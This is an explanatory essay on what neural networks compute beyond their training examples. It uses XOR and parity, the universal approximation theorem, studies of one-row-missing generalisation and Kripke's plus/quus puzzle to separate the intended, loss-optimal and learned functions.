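# Fitting the training data and learning the intended function: what a neural network computes where its examples leave the answer open

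## What does a neural network approximate when it is trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers use networks for tasks whose rules nobody can write down directly, such as recognising objects in photographs or translating text. They collect example inputs with their desired outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The trained network gives an output for every possible input, including the many that were not among the examples. It can match every example and still give outputs on other inputs that differ from what the engineers intended.

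### Networks, losses and training

In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, information passes one way, from input to output, through layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. Two common activation functions are the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. The layers between input and output are "hidden" because, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in their 2016 textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the training data give desired outputs for the last layer only. A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

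G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is the list of input numbers, σ the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ the weights and bias of hidden unit j, and αⱼ the weight on that unit's output. Without σ the whole sum would collapse into a linear function of x, however large N was.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A usual choice is the mean squared error, which is the average over the examples of the squared difference between actual and desired output. Gradient descent calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to compute these rates of change efficiently in networks with hidden units, by working backwards from the error at the output. For linear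 units with no hidden layer, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it if the steps are small enough. With hidden units, the loss can have several local minima, so gradient descent may not reach the lowest, though this seldom caused trouble in their simulations.

The training distribution gives the probability that each possible input appears as a training example. Its support is the set of inputs with probability above zero. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible inputs, weighted by these probabilities. It usually can't be computed, so training lowers the average loss over a finite sample instead. An input with probability zero contributes nothing to either average.

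### The universal approximation theorem

A neural network can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain, meaning a closed and bounded set of inputs such as the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. More precisely, for any such function f and any error ε > 0, there exist a finite number N of hidden units and a set of weights for which the network's output G(x) satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the domain. People often shorten this theorem to "a network can approximate any function" when they justify using neural networks.

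Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this on the unit cube for any continuous sigmoidal activation, with no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it on every compact set for any "squashing function", which rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling and may have jumps. Four years later, Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that a continuous activation function works exactly when it is not a polynomial, as the blog post *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* recounts. In all these versions, the number of units N depends on the function and the allowed error, and no single N works for every continuous function.

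*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) gives a simple proof of the result for one input. The target g is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and never changes faster than M units of output per unit of input. Dividing the interval into pieces of width ε/M ensures that g changes by at most ε within each piece. Each piece has one hidden unit that switches on at the piece's left end and stays on from there. The first unit's output weight is the starting value of g, and each later unit's weight is the change in g since the previous left end. The sum is a staircase that equals g at the left end of every step and is never more than ε away from it. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this takes 100 hidden units. Michael Nielsen's online textbook chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function* describes a similar network as a lookup table, which seems right.

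The number of units the table needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Sutherland notes that no construction avoids this for arbitrary continuous functions. Cybenko had "focused only on existence" but already suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

The theorem leaves open more than the network's size. The staircase construction uses the values of g at 100 evenly spaced points and a known limit on how fast g can change between them. Training has only the examples that happened to be collected, wherever they fell, and no guarantee about the target anywhere else. The existence of good weights also doesn't provide a way to find them. Sutherland points out that finding the weights with the lowest loss is NP-hard in general, even for a single ReLU with squared error. *Deep Feedforward Networks* adds that no universal procedure can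 take a training set and choose a function that will be right on points outside it. The literature has not always distinguished the existence of good weights from learning. Hornik (1991) wrote in an abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", where "learned" means only that approximating weights exist.

Hornik and colleagues also showed that a network with n hidden units can exactly reproduce any n output values at n distinct inputs, whether the values come from a sensible rule or from coin tosses. A perfect fit therefore proves little by itself. Hutter observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that fitting points exactly does not constrain the network away from those points.

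### Which failures did the 1989 paper allow for?

Hornik and colleagues argued that because their theorem shows that suitable networks exist, any lack of success in applications "must arise" from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. They did not list the possibility that the training data are consistent with more than one target function.

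A shortage of examples arguably counts as "inadequate learning", since the paper discusses learning as statistical estimation and looks forward to results in which the number of hidden units grows slowly enough with the number of training examples to avoid overfitting. But a region of inputs that never supplies any examples does not fit under that heading, because of how the paper measures distance between functions. Besides the error bound that holds everywhere on a compact set, it uses a measure based on the probability with which each input occurs, which treats two functions as equivalent if they differ only on inputs of probability zero. This is ordinary practice in analysis and does not weaken the theorem. However, if the probabilities are those of the training distribution, a network that is wrong throughout a region that distribution never samples counts as the same function as its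 target.

The list of three is therefore defensible as long as the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training inputs. If they do not, an engineer who relied on the list would look for a fault in the optimiser or add hidden units, even though the error was possible because the training examples did not rule it out.

### XOR and parity

Unlike a function on a continuous domain, which has infinitely many possible inputs, a Boolean function can be listed in full. Each of its n variables takes one of two values, so there are exactly 2ⁿ possible inputs. The standard small example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The left half of the table shows XOR in the 0/1 coding and the right half in the ±1 coding.

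| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | s₁ | s₂ | s₁s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The conversion is s = 1 − 2x in one direction and x = (1 − s)/2 in the other, so 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. Its convenience is that XOR turns into plain multiplication, s₁s₂. In 0/1 coding the same function is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. (Some authors send 0 to −1 instead, which makes XOR equal to −s₁s₂.)

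A single linear unit with a threshold cannot compute XOR. Such a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The output for (0, 0) must be 0, so b < 0. The outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) must be 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + b ≥ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. But the output for (1, 1) must be 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, the two with output 1 are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Minsky and Papert made this limitation famous in 1969, and XOR became a popular test for learning algorithms.

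One hidden unit removes the obstacle. In Rumelhart and colleagues' network, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives each input with weight +1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and switches on when its total exceeds 0.5. For the inputs 0 and 1, the total is 1, so the output is 1. For 1 and 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0. Larger Boolean functions need more units but can be built in the same way, since each is a combination of AND, OR and NOT. The course notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) show how to build all three from ReLUs.

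Parity extends XOR to n bits and is true when an odd number of them are 1. In the ±1 coding it is the product s₁s₂⋯sₙ. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so no group of fewer than n bits carries any information about it when all inputs are equally likely. Each added bit doubles the number of rows in the truth table, while the number of possible functions grows far faster, as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Parity is one of 16 Boolean functions of two bits, 256 of three and 65,536 of four.

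### The intended, the loss-optimal and the learned function

Training a network involves three functions, and people may mean any of them when they talk about "the function the network approximates."

The intended function is the input-output rule that the designer wants the network to compute on every input that may occur in use. If the designer wants XOR on two bits, the intended function is the table above.

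The loss-optimal function is the one with the lowest expected loss under the training distribution, among the functions the network can represent. Suppose, for example, that the four rows of the XOR truth table are equally likely and the loss is squared error. The loss-optimal function for a linear model is then the constant 0.5, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows, and its loss is 0.25. A network with two hidden ReLUs can represent XOR, so its loss-optimal function is XOR, with a loss of zero. Several functions may tie for the lowest loss, in which case they are all loss-optimal and the loss gives no basis for choosing among them.

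The learned function is the function the network computes with its trained weights, on both seen and unseen inputs. On the four rows of the XOR table, it might give 0.03, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.04, which round to XOR's outputs. It also has values at inputs outside the table, such as (0.5, 0.5), where networks that agree on all four rows can differ.

### Four ways to miss the intended function

The linear model that outputs 0.5 everywhere fails for lack of capacity, because no setting of its weights computes XOR. A network with two hidden ReLUs can give the same outputs because of a failure of optimisation. If all its weights and hidden biases start at zero and its output bias starts at 0.5, the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights or biases, even though better weights exist. This is one reason practitioners start from small random weights.

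A small sample can miss some rows by chance, and more data from the same source fixes this. If all four rows are equally likely, the chance that at least one is missing after four independent draws is 1 − 4!/4⁴, about 91 per cent. After twenty draws it falls to about 1.3 per cent.

None of these remedies fixes a failure of specification. Suppose the designer wants XOR but the process that supplies examples never produces the input (1, 1). Then XOR and OR, which differ only on that input, both have an expected loss of zero. A larger network, a better optimiser or more examples from the same process will not break the tie. Now suppose (1, 1) does appear, but always with the wrong label, 1 instead of 0. Then OR alone minimises the expected loss, and better training makes the network compute OR more exactly. Both cases fall under the specification gap, which is any difference between the intended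 function and what the training data and loss single out.

Statistical learning theory has standard names for two of the four failures. Approximation error is the loss that remains because the class of functions is too narrow, and estimation error is the further loss from choosing within the class on a finite sample. Both are differences in expected loss under the distribution that supplies the examples, so neither includes errors on inputs that this distribution never produces. Testing on held-out examples from the same source misses these errors too.

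| Failure | Loss on the training examples | Loss on fresh examples from the same distribution | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | high | high | a larger or different network |
| Optimisation | high | high | a different start or a better search |
| Sample size | low | high | more examples from the same source |
| Specification | can be low | can be low | different examples, labels or loss, or a suitable inductive bias |

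Inductive bias, in the last row, is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another that fits equally well. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Deep learning is function approximation* imagines a perfectly trained network. The network would be optimal at minimising loss on the training distribution, but one would have to trust its inductive biases to produce the desired behaviour anywhere else. In practice they often do, though the approximation theorem does not explain why.

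## Do all networks that solve XOR compute the same function?

Networks that get all four rows of the XOR table right compute the same Boolean function, but they can give opposite answers at real-valued inputs between those four points.

### Three exact formulas

Each of these functions reproduces all four rows exactly:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f₂ = |x₁ − x₂|

f₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

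The first function, f₁, is a network with two hidden ReLUs, and so is f₂, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The third, f₃, is the polynomial form of XOR, and its graph is curved. The output of a finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so no such network computes f₃ exactly over the whole square, although a large enough one can approximate it as closely as desired.

| Input | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
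| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (¼, ¾) | 1 | ½ | ⅝ |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (½, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (2, 2) | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The three functions agree along all four edges of the unit square and differ inside it. If the designer rounds outputs to 0 or 1, f₁ outputs 1 on three quarters of the square, f₃ on half of it and f₂ on one quarter. f₁ and f₂ then disagree on half of the square.

Infinitely many other functions also solve XOR exactly. Adding c·x₁(1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₂) to any of the three leaves the values at the corners unchanged and shifts the value at the centre, (½, ½), by c/16, so an exact solution can take any value there.

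### Which answer is right at (½, ½)?

Which function is intended depends on what the inputs stand for. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two events, and the designer wants the probability that exactly one of them happens. If the events are independent, this is x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁), which equals f₃. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for XOR. Each unit in its networks learns by gradient descent which of the 16 two-input Boolean functions to apply, and this requires versions of those functions that accept values between 0 and 1.

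Without independence, the probability of exactly one event is x₁ + x₂ − 2p, where p is the probability that both happen. The largest possible p is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and this gives |x₁ − x₂|, or f₂. The smallest possible p is x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, and this gives f₁. So f₁ and f₂ are the highest and lowest possible probabilities of exactly one event. For example, suppose two events each have probability ½. If they are heads and tails on the same toss of a fair coin, exactly one always happens, and f₁ is right. If both are heads on that toss, they happen together or not at all, and f₂ is right. If they are heads on two separate coins, they are independent, and f₃ is right.

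The inputs need not be probabilities. If they are readings from two gauges and the output should measure how much the readings differ, the designer wants f₂. If they are the openings of two valves that should together supply one unit of flow, f₁ fits better, since two half-open valves supply as much as one fully open valve. An engineer working with digital signals may want (½, ½) to raise an alarm, in which case all three functions are wrong.

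If a network only ever receives zeros and ones, the intended function is the truth table, and a network that fits the whole table has learned it. This applies to Petersen and colleagues' networks after training, when they keep only the most likely gate at each unit and all values passed between gates are Boolean. The choice of formula can affect which gates training selects, but not what a selected gate does. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, build ReLU networks that exactly reproduce circuits of AND, OR and XOR gates. They measure error as the share of Boolean inputs that a network gets wrong, which is zero for both f₁ and f₂.

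### The solutions in weight space

The usual small network for XOR has two hidden units and one output unit, with six weights and three biases. The XOR truth table imposes four conditions on these nine parameters, so we would expect a five-dimensional family of solutions. Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, proved that sigmoid networks have a manifold, or continuous family, of solutions for XOR with a mean squared error of zero. (A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so an error of exactly zero requires targets slightly inside that range, such as 0.1 and 0.9.) The experiments in the LessWrong post *Broad basins and data compression* traced such a family numerically, starting from a trained nine-parameter XOR network and stepping from one solution to another in directions in which the loss hardly changes. These steps preserve the outputs for the four XOR inputs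 but generally alter the outputs for inputs between them.

The differences between those outputs are easiest to see with threshold units. In *Learning XOR*, Bland (1998) worked through every case for the nine-parameter network. A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits, so three units allow 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Sixteen of these compute XOR, and together they fill about 0.00076 of the weight space. When Bland switched to sigmoid units, the solutions still fell into sixteen separate regions.

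Many of the sixteen are copies of one another. Swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the output, and neither does negating a hidden unit if the output unit compensates. Without these copies, only two designs remain. One computes OR and NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) in the hidden layer and takes the AND of the results. The other computes "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁" and takes the OR.

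These two designs always disagree at (½, ½). A threshold unit is on everywhere on one side of a straight line and off on the other, so if it is on at two points it is also on halfway between them, and the same holds for off. In the first design both hidden units are on at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they are also on at the midpoint, and the network outputs 1. In the second, both are off at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they are also off at the same midpoint, and the network outputs 0. Functions f₁ and f₂ are the ReLU counterparts of the two designs. Adding up Bland's volumes for the sixteen regions gives one third of the total to the first design and two thirds to the second, so a solution drawn at random from Bland's weight space would output 1 at the centre about one time in three.

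Gradient descent does not choose at random, though, and there is little evidence about which solutions it reaches. *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks*, another LessWrong post, describes training the network with two hidden sigmoid units 100 times and grouping the results by their final weights. The networks in the largest group got only three of the four rows right. Those that got all four right formed a single group and had similar decision regions on the unit square. Their hidden units computed NAND and NOR, and their output unit computed what the post calls an implication gate. This is the first design with its OR unit negated, so such a network should answer 1 at the centre. But no run produced the mirror image, with NAND and NOR swapped, even though the network is symmetrical and should produce both equally often. The experimenters attribute this to the small sample, which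 makes it hard to conclude that training favours the first design.

The many failed runs could mean that gradient descent gets trapped. Blum also reported a manifold of local minima with an error above zero. According to Bland, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers later proved that these points are saddle points, from which the error still falls in some direction. Bland then ran gradient descent from one representative of each of the 2,744 combinations. About 85 per cent of the runs failed to reach a solution in a practical number of steps. They had stalled on plateaux and in trenches, but from every stopping point Bland found a path of steadily falling error to a solution. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* that the numbers of local minima and saddle points in XOR networks grow rapidly with the number of nodes. A stalled network can be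 identified by its score on the table, but the two successful designs can't be told apart this way because their scores are identical.

### One function, several algorithms

Two networks can also give the same output for every real-valued input but compute those outputs differently. This is a weaker kind of difference, since no test of inputs and outputs can detect it. In the basin-volume experiments, at least one network with three hidden units had two that computed the same logic function, and each supplied half of the weight into the output. Deleting one of the pair changed the network's classifications, and then doubling the output weight of the other restored them. A network with one such unit at double weight has the same outputs as a network with two at single weight, but the two networks respond differently to damage.

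Even a fixed set of weights may not determine which algorithm a network uses. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) constructs an XOR network and has two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, interpret it. The hidden layer has three steep sigmoid units: h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂ and h₃ computes AND. The output unit switches on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds ½.

Alice groups the sum as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). On Boolean inputs these terms are "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the output unit computes their OR. Bob adds 1 to the sum and groups it as (1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃), whose terms are NAND and OR. The threshold also rises by 1, to 1½, so the output unit computes their AND. In the earlier networks with two hidden units, these two designs required different weights and disagreed at the centre, but here one set of weights supports both descriptions.

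The post's conclusion that both students are correct holds at the corners. At (0.7, 0.7), the three hidden units output about 0.99, 0.99 and 0.08, and the network's answer is 1. Alice's two signals, "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", are both about 0.92, but those statements cannot both be true. Bob's OR signal is about 1.91, which is not a truth value. Both groupings are still valid arithmetic at this point, but neither student's logical labels apply.

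The example illustrates a larger study by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into understandable algorithms, leads to a unique explanation by its own criteria. Their networks were small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its units, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect mappings, none of which included an unnecessary neuron. Larger networks had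 even more explanations.

Some of the 45,543 probably differ only in labeling, since one can often relabel a unit as its negation and adjust the labels downstream. Alice's and Bob's readings differ by more than that, and neither meets the study's criteria better than the other.

### When does the internal difference matter?

Differences between networks that solve XOR do not matter if nobody will modify the network and people have checked its outputs on every input it will receive. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict and control the network. The differences matter when somebody edits the network, trains it further or relies on an explanation of its internal workings to predict its behaviour on untested inputs.

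*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, and that both draw the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent on the finished image. The image shows each network's entire behaviour, so the two behave identically. Their internal structure differs, because the evolved network kept separate regularities largely separate while the trained one split and mixed them. Changing individual weights altered the image in far more meaningful ways in evolved networks than in trained ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the same disorder in large models harms generalisation and later learning.

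Such differences are easy to misjudge, as work on language models shows. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with common tokens had different connections from those found with rare ones. However, connections specific to one frequency band also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The search method had apparently extracted the same computation in several forms. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable in function. Researchers therefore need to test case by case whether two circuits are the same mechanism.

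Interventions on neurons have a similar ambiguity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Overwriting the selected neurons with their activity from the first step alone made the models answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three models, overwriting all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce the effect. An experimenter who had found only one of those subsets could easily have taken it for the place where the model works out the answer.

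## What does a network answer for the one case left out of training?

Suppose a network trains on every row of a truth table except one. Two Boolean functions fit the training rows perfectly, one for each possible output on the missing row. The network's output for that row depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

XOR without the row (1, 1) is a small example, since OR fits the other three rows equally well. A doorbell with two buttons computes OR if it rings when you press either button or both. A hall light with a switch at each end can be wired to compute XOR, so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone who had never seen both buttons pressed, or both switches up, would have made the same three observations about the bell and the light.

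Leaving out the row also makes the table easier to fit. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but it can fit these three rows by switching on when x₁ + x₂ ≥ ½. Any threshold unit that fits them must output 1 for (1, 1), since otherwise it would compute XOR. A network with hidden units could fit the same three rows and output either 0 or 1 for (1, 1).

### Four-bit parity with one row missing

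Researchers who tested backpropagation on parity had typically put the whole table into the training set, so they learned only whether a network could fit it. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, trained networks on 15 of the 16 rows of 4-bit parity and tested them on the remaining row, chosen at random. The networks had one hidden layer of between 3 and 80 units. For each size, Thornton collected 20 runs that ended with negligible error on the training rows. The average error on the missing row was very high at every size and tended to be much worse than the 0.5 that coin tosses would give. Because all these runs fit the training rows, neither a lack of capacity nor a stalled optimiser can explain the errors.

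A learner that had found nothing useful in the data should be right about half the time. Thornton's explanation for the worse result is that deleting a row creates a misleading association in the rows that remain. Suppose the missing input is 1111, whose correct output is 0 because it contains an even number of 1s. In the full table, knowing some of the bits but not all of them says nothing about the output. After the deletion, it does:

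| What is known about the input | Share of rows with output 1, full table | Share with output 1, without 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The same counts hold for every other bit, pair and triple, so all of them favour output 1 for the missing input, whose correct output is 0. The least-squares linear fit to the fifteen rows is (4 + k)/11, where k is the number of 1s in the input. It gives 8/11, or about 0.73, for 1111. A linear fit cannot match all fifteen rows, so this value only indicates which output they favour.

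With more bits, the single-bit association becomes very weak. For 10-bit parity, the share rises only from 256 of 512 to 256 of 511. But with any number of bits, every input that differs from the missing one in a single bit has the opposite output, so a learner that copies the answer from the nearest examples will always get the missing case wrong.

Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, reported an even clearer case. Thornton trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees by repeatedly splitting the examples on one variable, on each of the 16 possible training sets with one row missing. It got the missing row wrong every time.

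### The effect of recoding the inputs

Thornton's other main example looks less artificial. Its 16 rows are short statements such as "person consumes heat" (yes), "person consumes electricity" (no) and "computer consumes electricity" (yes). Each combines one of two subjects, one of two verbs and one of four substances. If the words of each kind are numbered from zero, the answer is yes exactly when the numbers have an even sum, so the problem is related to parity. Backpropagation did about as well as chance on the left-out rows, and C4.5 again got all 16 wrong.

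Thornton then gave each word its own 0/1 input. With this coding, backpropagation reliably got the missing row right, even with only two hidden units. The same recoding did not help with 4-bit parity.

This success doesn't fit easily with the explanation based on misleading associations. If "person consumes heat" is missing, only one of the three remaining statements about heat has the answer yes, and only three of the seven about persons do. The individual words therefore favour no, but the network answered yes, probably because heat and moisture have the same answers in the other three combinations of subject and verb. A network that treats the two substances alike can take its answer from "person consumes moisture", which is in the training set. The recoding thus changed what the network learned about the missing row without adding any facts about it. In 4-bit parity, no other row can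 replace the missing one like this.

### XOR in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can fail in the same way. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained small transformers to output the XOR of the first two bits of a 15-bit input and ignore the other 13. The training data contained no input whose first two bits were both 1. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the trained transformer got 100 per cent of the seen inputs right and 0 per cent of the unseen ones, which means it computed OR instead of XOR.

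Ma and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to fit the seen data with the simplest polynomial that works. On these three rows, that polynomial is x₁ + x₂, which equals 2 at (1, 1). It correctly predicts the direction of the error they measured, but probably not its size. In their ±1 coding, the correct output for the missing case is +1, OR gives −1 and the polynomial gives −3. The average squared error over the test set was 1.41. If a quarter of the test inputs were unseen and nearly all the error came from them, the average squared error on those inputs was about 5.6, whereas the polynomial would have produced 16. The transformers' typical output was therefore nearer to −1 than to −3.

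Ma and colleagues then changed the answer by adding a "logical mask" to the attention layers. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions in the input and turns these scores into weights. Each position then receives a weighted average of information from the others. The mask adds log σ(Mᵢⱼ) to the score for positions i and j, where σ is the sigmoid and Mᵢⱼ is a trainable number. For pairs that should interact, M starts at +20, which leaves the score almost unchanged. For all other pairs, it starts at −20, which multiplies their weight by roughly two billionths before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The mask for XOR favours interaction between the first two bits and suppresses interaction with the other 13.

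With this mask, all five runs got every unseen input right. The controls show which parts of the change mattered. Every version in the table scored 100 per cent on the seen inputs.

| Version of the transformer | Average accuracy on unseen inputs |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0% |
| Trainable mask starting from random values or zeros | 0% |
| Same attention pattern, built into the initial attention weights instead | 0% |
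| Task-specific mask starting at ±1 or ±5 | 0% |
| Task-specific mask starting at ±10 | 59% |
| Task-specific mask, fixed during training | 80% |
| Task-specific mask starting at ±20, trainable | 100% |

Extra parameters alone made no difference. Starting with the right attention pattern also made no difference if training could easily erase it. The versions with the pattern in their initial attention weights began with almost the same attention as the masked transformer, but lost the pattern during training.

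The mask contains information about which bits matter, but XOR and OR depend on the same two bits, so this information does not logically settle the choice between them. The mask makes training more likely to end at XOR without ruling out OR, and the experiments do not fully explain why. Its designers also knew the intended function. For another task, the majority vote of three bits, they blocked the pairwise interactions that the wrong completion relied on. They acknowledge that their approach amounts to an "oracle assumption", since designers may not have such knowledge for other tasks. The experiment shows that a transformer can reach XOR without seeing (1, 1), but the information that favoured XOR came from the designers.

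If the intended function had been OR, the training data would have been the same, but the ordinary transformer would have scored 100 per cent on the unseen inputs and the masked one 0 per cent.

### The dispute between Thornton and Damper

Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark used the parity results to argue that learning methods without suitable prior knowledge will find relational rules, which concern how inputs relate to one another (such as whether two of them are equal), only by luck. Damper replied in 1997 that generalisation is not a relevant issue for parity. In *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), he maintained that we can infer nothing from the failures about backpropagation or about learning in general. He argued that different algorithms will fail in different ways, and that one of them may produce the "intended" function by luck.

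Damper's premise is correct, because two functions fit any 15 rows of 4-bit parity: parity itself and one that differs from it only on the sixteenth row. If the designer wanted the second function, the training set and the trained learner would stay the same, but C4.5's score on the missing rows would go from 0 out of 16 to 16 out of 16. A bigger table would not help. Twenty-bit parity has 1,048,576 rows, and two functions still fit the training data when only one row is left out.

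Thornton and Clark (1998), in *Reading the generalizer's mind*, answered that Damper's arguments could also lead to other conclusions. Thornton had made the positive case in 1995. He especially doubted that generalisation is impossible when only one row is missing. He also denied that parity is a mathematical curiosity, because practical learning problems often involve complex relational rules, and any such rule is likely to show little association between single inputs and outputs.

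The second argument has some force, but Thornton's own examples limit it. One of his relational rules, the absolute difference between two numbers, produced strong associations between single inputs and outputs in a training set of 13 examples. Another rule, from a learning competition, requires exactly two of six attributes to have their first value. A backpropagation network got every test case right on this rule after researchers recoded the attributes as 17 binary inputs. So a relational rule can be easier to complete than parity.

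With one row of 4-bit parity left out, the remaining 15 rows contain 28 pairs whose inputs differ in a single bit, and the output changes in every pair. A person who noticed this would extend the pattern to the missing row and get parity's answer. But a person who noticed that the four rows nearest the missing one all have the same output would predict that output, which is the opposite answer. Both patterns are in the data, and the 15 rows don't determine which one should continue.

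### Plus, quus and the intended completion

Philosophers know this problem from an example in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. All the person's earlier answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks why 125 is the right answer rather than 5.

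According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the speaker perfect access to every fact about their past behaviour and state of mind, and still asks which fact makes it true that they meant addition. She is not asking which hypothesis is more likely. Kripke rejected several candidates. A general instruction learned at school fails because one can interpret it in a deviant way too. The speaker's dispositions also fail, because the speaker has none for numbers too large to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Kripke also rejected the appeal to addition's greater simplicity.

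A designer can say which function they intended much more easily for a Boolean function than for addition. Writing down the missing row, "(1, 1) → 0", is enough, at least for practical purposes, whereas nobody can write down the whole addition table. The XOR network's only difficulty is that the training data leave out the fourth row, which its designer knows.

A designer could also require the completed function to have a general property. XOR changes its output whenever one input bit changes, while OR does not. If the function must have this symmetry, the row (0, 1) → 1 implies (1, 1) → 0. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) similarly uses symmetries to describe mathematically what it means to extend a rule on lists to longer inputs. Like Ma and colleagues' mask, such a requirement is information beyond the observed rows, which may suggest the property but cannot guarantee it.

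Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that no finite test, even one with unfamiliar inputs, can establish that a model has learned the general rule. They also argue that building in a bias can help a model with a particular rule but does not give it a general ability to follow rules. In their addition experiments, models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Several methods from the literature improved accuracy on the longer numbers but did not prevent the collapse.

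Barman and colleagues present the collapse as a prediction of the plus/quus problem. This seems too strong. Kripke's argument applies equally to people, who mostly do continue with addition. It implies that past examples leave the continuation open, but not that a learner will continue badly, which is an empirical question about that learner.

### What the missing row can say about the learner

Damper's conclusion is therefore stronger than his premise supports. If the training rows leave the answer open but networks of many sizes still tend to give the same one, something other than the rows must explain the agreement, perhaps the training procedure, the architecture or the coding of the inputs. Thornton's results are evidence about that shared inductive bias whichever answer the designer wanted, and they count as failures only if the designer wanted parity.

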